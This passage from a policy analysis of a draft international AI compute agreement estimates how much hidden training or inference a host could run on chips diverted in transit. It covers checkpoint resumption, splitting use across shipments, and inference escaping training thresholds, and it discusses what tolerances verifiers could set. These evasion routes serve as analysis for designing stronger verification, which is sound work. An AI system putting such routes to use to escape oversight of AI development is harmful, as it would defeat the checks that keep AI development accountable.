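The shipments don't all have to contain the same chips. A checkpoint is a set of tables of numbers, so any system with enough memory can load it. Rahman cites two experiments that mixed chip types in a single run without making the model worse. The host would still have to divide the model differently for each type and have working software for all of them. It could prepare for H100s and Blackwell chips, but a batch of unfamiliar chips might have to be repacked before the software ran properly.

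Idle gaps lengthen a training run, and a developer eventually does better to start again with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Ten shipments a month apart would just fit within that time. Rahman's two-year limit for a hidden run would allow longer gaps.

Each secretly used shipment also gives the verifier another chance to catch the host. If the verifier had a 5 per cent chance of noticing the secret use of any one shipment, and the chances were independent, the host would have a 40 per cent chance of being caught at least once over ten shipments. At 20 per cent per shipment, the figure rises to 89 per cent. Even fairly weak checks would therefore make a long series risky if they applied to every shipment, whereas a single large diversion would expose the host only once.

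A checkpoint could also date from before the agreement. If a treaty stopped a leading developer mid-run, the developer would still have the unfinished model and everything needed to continue training it. Suppose the run had reached 9.5 × 10^25 of a planned 10^26 FLOP. The last 5 × 10^24 would take 10,000 H100s about six days. A host could therefore finish the model at a prepared site in one window, even though it could never have trained it there from scratch. Counting the operations performed in transit would not be enough to detect this, so an agreement would have to cover unfinished runs separately, for example by requiring developers to declare their checkpoints and put them under supervision.

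### Why the same number of operations buys more each year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation by improving model design, the procedure for adjusting parameters and, above all, the selection of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three well-known estimates of the overall pace. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold per year, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold.

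Patel and Han got a lower figure by direct experiment. They trained small models with each year's public recipe and each year's public data, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Since the two effects were mostly independent, the combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the largest run used only 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than three hours. Patel and Han also think careful data selection may matter less for large models.

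The table shows how many years it would take, at several constant rates of progress, for 10^24 FLOP to achieve as much as the computation used to train each of three existing models. The number of years is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's training computation to 10^24 FLOP, divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. The tenfold rate is an assumption, included to show the effect of much faster progress.

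| Yearly gain | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 4-fold | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | 0.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The years are counted from when each model was trained. DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024, so at a threefold rate a developer could already train an equivalent model within the Strict Threshold. The prepared site's 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train an equivalent of GPT-5 about two years after OpenAI trained the original, sometime in 2027, even if the host was still using H100s.

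The newest evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers track it as a shared measure of progress. He also thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

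METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Efficiency may not be improving seven times as fast as before, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, and the record doesn't separate the two causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump mostly shows OpenAI catching up. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, on a much larger stock of chips. If so, the jump was a one-time gain, and the rate of improvement could be lower after it.

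The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. The blog expresses doubt about this, and it would be surprising if the whole improvement since February were an illusion, given how much more capable the models have become.

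Anthropic's statement about its own models is more useful for judging a hidden run, because it concerns computation directly. The company says most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with at most a fifth of the computation used for Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a trend that would have implied much larger runs by 2026. backslashN calls Anthropic's figure very bad news for agreements that rely on controlling computation, because small unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers expected.

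A hidden run may not benefit from all of this progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs and are worthwhile only in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Estimates based on efficiency gains in the largest models could therefore be too high for a host with 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP.

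Leading developers keep their best training methods secret, so a haulier or a state without a strong AI industry would have to rely on published work, unlike a government that could call on a leading laboratory. An effective agreement should also slow progress in training methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into more efficient training for this reason, although they still expect models trained at the Strict Threshold to be more capable by the time any agreement takes effect.

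A threefold yearly gain is a reasonable central assumption for estimating hidden training, with the twofold rate as a low case for hosts that depend on public methods. The 2026 evidence makes a faster rate plausible for hosts with access to a leading developer's knowledge, but it doesn't yet support a specific number.

### What the number of operations doesn't predict

Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which pretraining runs that use more computation clearly achieve lower loss. They also find that computation gives some indication of a model's average score over many tasks. It is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task, where the choice of training technique can matter more than the amount of training. A verifier who knows that a host performed 10^24 FLOP can therefore roughly guess the general quality of the resulting model, but not how good it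 is at finding software flaws or designing proteins.

Two models trained with very different amounts of computation can be about equally good. Transformer reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. By the estimates above, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its competitors had made.

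Models with nearly the same pretraining can also differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss, as an alternative to FLOP, also fails to capture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

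Even knowing a model's exact loss wouldn't be enough to tell which abilities it has. OpenAI reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute behind the draft agreement, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer a question after training has finished.

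Specialized models are the clearest case where a small amount of computation can matter. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a narrow model could be dangerous with less training computation than a general one. With slightly more than 10^23 FLOP from a shipment of chips, someone could train a biological model that the order would have covered, although a general-purpose model trained with the same amount would be far behind today's best.

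## What could be done by running existing models

Instead of training a model, a host that diverts chips could load an already trained one onto them, run it for a week and keep the output. This suits a short window better than training does, and the computation doesn't count toward limits on training.

### Why inference suits a short window

Separate copies of a model can work independently, so the host can start the first copy as soon as one server or rack is running. A training run in the 14-day example has to wait two days for installation and another day for testing the whole cluster. If each server begins work once it is connected, and the host packs them up one by one on the last day, the average server computes for about 10.5 days. Eight days is therefore a cautious assumption for inference, but it keeps the results comparable with those for training.

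Faults also disrupt inference less than training. One broken server can stop a training run, but in inference usually only the answers being generated on that server are lost, and the other copies of the model keep running.

Scattering the chips barely reduces their efficiency at running existing models, because the copies have no updates to exchange. A hundred lorries with 100 H100s each would train a model at perhaps 10 to 30 per cent efficiency, but they could run a hundred separate sets of models at full speed. Each lorry would only need to send and receive text. At about four bytes per token, 100,000 tokens a second is about 3 Mbit/s, which a mobile phone connection can carry. A trillion tokens is about 4 TB, so the host could carry away the results of the whole window on a few hard drives.

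### The model and the memory to hold it

The host needs a copy of the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone can download the weights of many strong models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using the ones that developers have released. The weights of the leading American models are secret, so only the developer, or a government or thief that had obtained a copy, could run those models.

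The chips also need enough memory to hold the model's weights. An H100 has 80 GB, and an eight-chip server has 640 GB. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B takes about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single chip. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which is slightly too large for one H100 server.

Newer models do not always need more memory. The memory figures in *RoofLang* (2026), a study of how to design inference systems, imply that the weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash take about 156 GB and those of the larger V4 Pro about 850 GB. V4 Flash fits easily on one H100 server, while V4 Pro needs two. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4 Flash on one server with four older AMD accelerators, which have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic even though the model stores most of its weights in that format. A host with a few outdated chips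 could therefore still run a 2026 model.

### Why memory speed limits the output

Generating a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 each use 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. At peak 8-bit speed, one H100 server could in theory process 214,000 tokens a second.

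Real servers generate far fewer tokens, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory before it can use them. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second. If it had room for the model and generated one answer at a time, it would have to read 37 GB for each token, so it could generate only about 90 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle 26,700.

Operators work around this by generating many answers at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But different answers use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large batch may require nearly all 671 billion parameters, which also makes it hard to run the model well on a single server. Each answer also needs its own working memory, the key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far. The cache limits how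 many answers fit on the chips, and the chips must read from it for every new token.

Long documents make this worse. According to *RoofLang*, V4 Pro reads 0.08 GiB of memory per token with 64,000 tokens of text and 1.0 GiB with a million, nearly 13 times as much. These figures already reflect the new models' smaller cache, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports is about 2 per cent of the size that a common earlier design would need for a million tokens.

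A model can process many of a prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic speed matters more for reading a prompt than for writing a response. Large operators therefore often use separate servers for the two stages.

The H200 shows how much memory matters, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. When R1 generates 50 tokens a second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second per chip, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74. Differences in software may explain part of this 13-fold gap. The two chips would appear equal in a register that lists only FLOP/s.

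### Checking a published serving figure

DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) gives 14,800 output tokens per second for each server of eight H800 chips. For the 10,000-chip example, the simplest calculation is:

- 1,250 servers × 14,800 = 18.5 million tokens per second
- 18.5 million × 14 days = 2.2 × 10^13 tokens
- 18.5 million ÷ 50 = 370,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second

(An agent here is one running instance of a model that works through a task in many steps, often using software tools.)

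Other teams have reached similar rates. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,282 tokens per second per H100 server with short prompts. By December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running models, had reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip, or 17,600 per server.

The rate of 14,800 tokens per second applies only to servers that generate output, and DeepSeek needs others to process prompts. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the company handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in one day, at a cost of $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour. That cost implies an average of 227 servers, each generating an average of about 8,600 output tokens per second. At this rate, the example's 14-day total falls to 1.3 × 10^13 tokens. With eight usable days at a prepared site, the total is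 7.4 × 10^12.

A bigger problem with the figure of 370,000 agents is that it assumes each agent gets 50 tokens a second. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22, and in the LMSYS test each answer grew by about 10 a second. A server must handle fewer agents at once to make each one faster, which reduces its total output. When SemiAnalysis measured this trade-off on H100s in February 2026, R1's highest total throughput was 1,376 tokens per second per chip, but it was only 74 at 50 tokens a second per user. These totals appear to include the prompts, which were eight times as long as the answers, so only about a ninth of the tokens were output. On that reading, 10,000 H100s would support about 1,600 R1 agents at 50 tokens a second. At DeepSeek's slower pace, they would support about 510,000.

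Output also depends on the network between servers. DeepSeek spreads each copy of the model that writes text over 18 servers with fast links. When LMSYS ran the model on pairs of servers instead, output per server fell to about a fifth. A host with only ordinary Ethernet would lose much of its output with a model this large, and would do better with a model that fits in a single server.

### One megawatt of agents

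A host with 1 MW can run about 770 H100s or 460 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The table gives eight days of output. Every row except the first assumes that the published rates include prompts eight times as long as the answers. If those rates are for output alone, the last two columns in those rows should be nine times as high. The row for H200s also assumes that they use as much power as H100s.

| Model and source of the rate | Chips | Tokens per second per agent | Agents at once | Output tokens in 8 days |
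|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, DeepSeek | 770 H100s | 21 | 39,000 | 5.7 × 10^11 |
| DeepSeek-R1, SemiAnalysis | 770 H100s | 50 | 130 | 4.4 × 10^9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, SemiAnalysis | 770 H100s | 50 | 15,000 | 5.3 × 10^11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis | 770 H200s | 13 | 2,400 | 2.2 × 10^10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Shan and colleagues | 460 B200s | 50 | 1,100 | 3.8 × 10^10 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 100 for the same power and time, mostly because of differences in model size, prompt length and the speed of each agent. A host that wanted many agents would choose a small model or accept slower agents. If it had a hard problem to solve, it would want the strongest model it could get, and could run perhaps one or two thousand agents.

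Software improvements can also quickly raise the number of tokens the same chips produce. The rate for V4 Pro on B200s comes from *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). With one widely used program, output per megawatt rose from 300,000 tokens a second on the day of the model's release to nearly 500,000 six weeks later.

Better hardware raises the total further. vLLM reports that a GB200 chip running DeepSeek's older models can read 26,200 tokens a second or write 10,100. If half the tokens are in prompts and half in answers, and the host splits its chips between reading and writing to match, the chips average about 7,300 output tokens a second each. One megawatt can power about 480 of these chips, which could write 2.4 × 10^12 tokens in eight days, four times the DeepSeek figure for H100s.

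At a prepared site with 13 MW, all of these amounts would be 13 times as large. The site could run about 200,000 gpt-oss-120B agents at 50 tokens a second.

### What the output could be used for

Research is the most open-ended use. The 1,100 V4 Pro agents on B200s would work about 213,000 agent-hours in eight days, as many hours as 107 people work in a year. They wouldn't be equal to 107 researchers, though, because agents duplicate one another's work, wait for tools to finish and make mistakes that somebody has to find. They also can't run laboratory experiments from a warehouse, and any AI experiments they ran would take up chips that the agents themselves need. Problems that agents can solve by reasoning, searching data or writing code suit a short window best. For example, a database search that took 20,000 agent-hours would keep all 1,100 agents busy for about 18 hours.

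Generating training data needs less judgement from the agents. At the DeepSeek rate, the 1 MW host could generate a billion tokens of examples in 20 minutes, enough to fine-tune another model on the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep. Over eight days it could generate 570 billion tokens, about a third of the data for a new 91-billion-parameter model. The quantity of data is therefore unlikely to be the constraint. The quality of the examples would be limited by the model that wrote them, unless the host had a way to select the best ones.

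The host could also use this capacity to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, producing 57 million if they average 10,000 tokens each. It could score the attempts and train on them later using other chips, but they become less useful as the model being trained diverges from the version that generated them. To get the full benefit, the host would have to update the model during the window.

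In cyber operations, many agents could search software for flaws at the same time. Their findings would remain useful after the chips were returned, until someone fixed the flaws. A two-week window would be poorly suited to an operation that needed agents to stay active for months.

Most of this work is also possible without diverting any chips. Companies sell access to strong models, and the draft agreement would allow that to continue. Sixteen H100s running for a year provide 5,840 chip-days, almost as many as the 6,160 that the 1 MW host gets from its window, but a host with a prepared site would get as many from the window as 16 chips provide in almost 14 years. Secretly using a shipment makes sense mainly for a host that is in a hurry, needs more than about a thousand chips, or has a task that a supervised provider would refuse or report.

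### Why training thresholds miss inference

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. Inference does not change the parameters, so running a model on ten thousand H100s for a year would add nothing to the total that the draft compares with its thresholds.

Reinforcement learning counts as training, but the definition doesn't settle whether generating the model's attempts counts if the host does it in one place and trains on them in another. This matters because generating the attempts takes much of the computation.

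Secretly running the chips would still break the draft's hardware rules whatever the chips were doing, so a verifier who detected them running wouldn't have to prove that they were training. But anyone who used the training thresholds to decide how much hidden operation is harmless would overlook what the chips could do by running existing models.

Counting inference operations as well would not close this gap. At DeepSeek's ratio of prompts to answers, and leaving out prompt text that the system had already processed and stored, the 1 MW host would perform about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in eight days. That is a fifth of what the same chips could do in training, because during inference they spend so much time waiting for memory. It is also barely above the post-training limit, although the host would have been running tens of thousands of agents. There is no obvious reason why using an existing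 model should become dangerous at the same amount of computation as training a new one.

Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference out. They want people to keep the benefits of existing models, and they argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. One safeguard they suggest for monitored sites is connecting chips with slow cables, which hinders training but still allows inference. Some AI companies monitor how customers use their models, for instance to detect attempts to make biological weapons. A host running its own copy in a warehouse would avoid this monitoring.

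### What has changed since August 2025

The drafters made this choice partly because, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem to them capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that once a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control its use as well as its training. They expected those controls to be more invasive.

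Models have since improved enough to put that judgement in doubt. OpenAI reports major mathematical results from its recent work, which show that running a model can now produce new research. Finding better training methods also requires mathematics and programming, but it takes experiments too, and success in one field doesn't guarantee success in another. Public models have also improved, and Shan and colleagues describe DeepSeek V4 as another step forward.

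A leading developer can combine its best models with unpublished methods and many chips for experiments. A haulier with a downloaded model would have none of these. A state that controlled a leading developer could have the models and methods, and might use a window to look for more efficient ways to train models. It could then test the most promising ones on chips it was allowed to keep, or on the next shipment.

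The August 2025 judgement is therefore no longer reliable for the strongest models. With public models, a week of hidden inference at 1 MW would still plausibly do little to bring superintelligence closer, but this becomes less plausible with each release. An agreement signed now would need a separate limit for inference that depends on which models a host could have.

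## How much hidden computation an agreement can tolerate

No verifier can prove that every chip in transit stayed off throughout the journey, so negotiators have to decide how much hidden computation to accept. An agreement's tolerance is the largest amount of hidden computation that could occur without defeating the agreement's purpose. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not specify a tolerance for transfers. Read literally, it prohibits running any cluster larger than 16 H100s outside a declared facility, however briefly.

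Negotiators could limit hidden computation to a fixed number of operations, set the limit relative to what a host could compute without the shipment, or set one limit for all transfers combined.

### A fixed number of operations

The draft's own thresholds are the obvious candidates for how much hidden computation to tolerate. Setting the tolerance below 10^22 FLOP would achieve little, because the draft allows anyone to do training runs that small without telling the authorities. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless to the drafters.

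A tolerance of 10^24 FLOP would be too high. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to show inspectors the training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. A host that could hide almost 10^24 FLOP would escape these checks and could use the run to test methods the agreement forbids.

The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is a better ceiling. The draft counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a host that starts with a downloaded model reaches the ban at 10^23 FLOP. A tolerance no higher than this would keep a single diversion below every outright ban. A diversion within that tolerance would also add fairly little to what hosts can already do, since 16 permitted H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

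Other proposals would lead to much higher figures. Koopmanschap and Barten list three that also set a training limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. The other two, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, would ban runs only above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. The 10,000 H100s in the example would need more than three years to reach 10^27, and eight days of hidden training at a prepared site would stay below 10^25. However, these two proposals also regulate computing speed, and 10,000 H100s are fast enough to need a licence under both. The tolerance depends both on what a host could do and on how dangerous the negotiators think a given amount of training is.

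### A comparison with permitted chips

A hidden run matters less if the host could do the same computation some other way. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s provides 16 × 14 = 224 chip-days in a fortnight, or 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. If negotiators used this as the tolerance, the chips in a 14-day transfer could together do that much unobserved computation, however many were shipped. The nominal yield of the example shipment is 625 times this tolerance. Even the host with 1 MW for eight days would exceed it more than 27-fold.

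The allowance would grow with the time chips spend in transit or storage. It would be 48 chip-days for a three-day delivery and 1,440 chip-days, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, for 90 days in storage. The latter is more than the post-training limit, so long storage periods would still need a fixed ceiling.

One critic of the draft disputed the number behind this benchmark, calculating that 16 H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic, would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest known training run, of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The critic argued that the limit could be higher, since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe. If training became ten times as efficient and a hidden run still had to take about 50 years, 64 H100s would be acceptable.

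The drafters replied that the disagreement is mostly about the training threshold. Their ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the compute in the training run the critic had in mind, and 64 H100s would reach it in six months. They also noted that developers can now train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, so the critic's method allows only 32 chips. The assumed tenfold gain in efficiency is also optimistic. If efficiency triples each year, it will rise tenfold in about two years, so the gain could stay that small for 50 years only if the agreement almost stopped progress in training methods.

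Scher and colleagues also had practical reasons for choosing a limit of 16. Very few individuals own that many H100s, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because clusters below about 100 chips are already difficult to find. They still think the limit may have to fall to eight.

The critic's case is reasonable if one would accept AI as capable as today's largest models, but the drafters want a margin below that level because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The dispute has limited effect for a 14-day transfer, because a limit of eight chips gives a tolerance of about 10^22 FLOP and a limit of 64 gives 7.7 × 10^22, both below the post-training limit.

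### A comparison with hidden chips

A state may also have undeclared chips. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommended course for AI policy. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can audit, and keep developing AI there under a shared limit on its capabilities (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

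The project also estimated how much China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of the 200 million in the scenario at the start of 2029. This does not allow for the chance that someone later finds the chips.

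The table shows how long hidden stocks of various sizes would take to match two of the yields from the example shipment. Two rows use estimates of smuggling into China in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The first row counts each of today's 20.2 million AI chips as one H100-equivalent.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time to match the nominal yield | Time to match 1 MW for 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
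| 0.1 per cent of today's chips | 20,000 | 7 days | 7 hours |
| Smuggled chips, low estimate | 290,000 | 12 hours | 31 minutes |
| Stock assumed in the Plan A scenario | 500,000 | 7 hours | 18 minutes |
| Smuggled chips, median estimate | 660,000 | 5 hours | 13 minutes |
| Plan A estimate, median | 1.5 million | 2 hours | 6 minutes |

Secretly running a shipment of 10,000 H100s for two weeks would add almost nothing to the project's median estimate of the computation a state could hide. But that estimate is for a future with far more computing power than exists today. If a state could hide only 20,000 chips, the shipment could add up to a week of their output.

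This kind of comparison also applies only to some hosts. Haulage companies and most governments have no secret stock of a million chips. Verifiers often won't know who is behind a diversion, so they can't safely assume that the host has a better option.

Percentages can also mislead. One per cent of 20 million chips is 200,000, but one per cent of 200 million is 2 million. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the total.

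### A budget for all transfers

A limit on each transfer doesn't limit the total. If about 20 million chips worldwide each had one unobserved hour, they could together provide 833,000 chip-days, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 70 times the Strict Threshold and slightly more than the outside estimate for GPT-5.

This total overstates the danger, because the hours would be spread over many carriers and owners, who would have to cooperate to train one model. An hour is also too short for most hosts to unpack and connect a large cluster. But a government could coordinate the carriers on its own territory and arrange longer gaps. It would therefore make sense to give each party to the agreement its own budget, covering all the transfers it controls. The budget should run for about as long as a hidden training run could last, which is between nine months and two years.

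Suppose each party had a limit of 10^23 FLOP a year, or 1,170 chip-days. One eight-day run with 1 MW would use more than five times that limit. If the limit applied to each transfer separately, 11 shipments could each stay just below it and together exceed the Strict Threshold.

Verifiers wouldn't know how much computing took place, so they would have to count against the year's allowance any computing they couldn't rule out. If they assumed that every unwatched chip ran at full speed, 84 H100s on one 14-day journey would use up the whole allowance. Honest carriers would exhaust it almost immediately unless they could provide evidence that the chips stayed off.

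The table compares the possible benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Chip-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 117 | 10^22 |
| 16 permitted H100s for 14 days | 224 | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Post-training limit | 1,170 | 10^23 |
| 16 permitted H100s for a year | 5,840 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Strict Threshold | 11,700 | 10^24 |
| One hour for each of 20 million chips | 833,000 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents for a day | 1.5 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |

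### Two arguments about small gaps

Someone who thinks that chips in transit are too small a gap to matter could argue as follows:

1. A state that intends to cheat will have hidden chips already.
2. Those chips can do far more computing than a shipment can during a short window.
3. Even the hidden chips would need many years to produce anything that threatened the other parties.
4. Secret use of shipments therefore makes no real difference, and inspectors should spend their time looking for hidden chips.

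The opposing argument starts from the way small violations could grow:

1. Computation from many shipments can add up to a prohibited training run.
2. The same amount of computation produces more capable AI each year, so a gap that is harmless now may not stay harmless.
3. The discovery of a violation could destroy the trust that holds the agreement together.
4. The parties should therefore close even small gaps.

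### Whether hidden stocks exist

There is good evidence that many chips have escaped official tracking. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

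Koopmanschap and Barten start from production figures. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

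An untraced chip isn't necessarily part of a secret programme. Smugglers hid their chips from American officials, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under an agreement. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run facilities probably don't exist today, although governments may build them once they take superintelligence more seriously. A state could therefore plausibly have a hidden stock of chips when an agreement begins, but nobody has shown that any state has one.

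If such a stock exists, it would easily outperform a shipment in the example. The claim that it would still take many years to become dangerous is harder to apply to the draft agreement than to Plan A. Alexander reports that under Plan A, a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Plan A lets the monitored projects keep advancing, with far more chips than the hidden one. The draft agreement would stop them, so a hidden project would be catching up with rivals that were no longer advancing.

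The draft's thresholds are also much lower. A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in 11 minutes and 10^26 in less than a day. If a state had that many hidden chips, the draft would already have failed at its main purpose, and securing shipments wouldn't fix that. The argument for ignoring transit is therefore strongest when the agreement is already failing. If inspectors find most hidden chips, shipments account for a larger share of the hidden computation that remains.

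Inspectors should not necessarily concentrate on hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the success of verification depends on the search for hidden capacity, but they advise against putting all research into it because progress may be easier elsewhere. It may be easier on transfers, for example, since the parties have to announce them in advance.

### Whether the yields add up

Computation from separate shipments adds up for a single host, because it can resume a saved training run on the next shipment. Answers or training data generated during each shipment also accumulate. A state that controlled its own carriers could continue this way for months.

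The yields of unrelated hosts don't add up in the same way. If 50 warehouse companies each secretly ran a few chips for their own purposes, they would be running 50 small projects. A budget for each party accounts for this by adding together only the transfers that one government controls.

### Whether the thresholds keep their meaning

Scher and colleagues point out that if training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same control over capabilities. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually exceed it.

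Progress can also come in jumps, so a limit could become outdated before anyone agrees to lower it. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued about a more extreme case, in which researchers find a method so efficient that superintelligence needs only modest hardware. One reader asked how any deal could survive if both governments knew the method and could each use it secretly. Another thought small laboratories were unlikely to find such a method because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, but an agreement that limits computing power couldn't do much about it.

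There is still a case for closing small gaps if progress is slower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that acquiring enough chips during transport becomes easier as a violation requires less computing. But permitted clusters become more dangerous at the same rate, so better control of shipments would solve only part of the problem.

The draft's Technical Body can test models trained within the limits to see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director can immediately change the training thresholds and the permitted cluster size. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A tolerance for transfers should be tied to these limits so that it changes with them. If negotiators set the tolerance at 10^23 FLOP and efficiency kept improving threefold a year,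 they would have to lower it to about 10^22 FLOP within two years.

### Whether a violation would end the agreement

The draft sets out several steps between a suspicion and a crisis. A state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused must allow access within 24 hours. After confirming a violation, the council can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Military force is a last resort.

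These steps would probably be enough to deal with a warehouse company that ran a few servers, but they look weaker when the suspect is the United States or China. The council acts by consensus, so either country could presumably block an inspection or a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone what to do.

The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence, so even a modest secret training run could look like the start of an attempt to escape the agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that suspicion of covert development could cause the agreement to collapse, so a gap in monitoring could do damage even if nobody used it.

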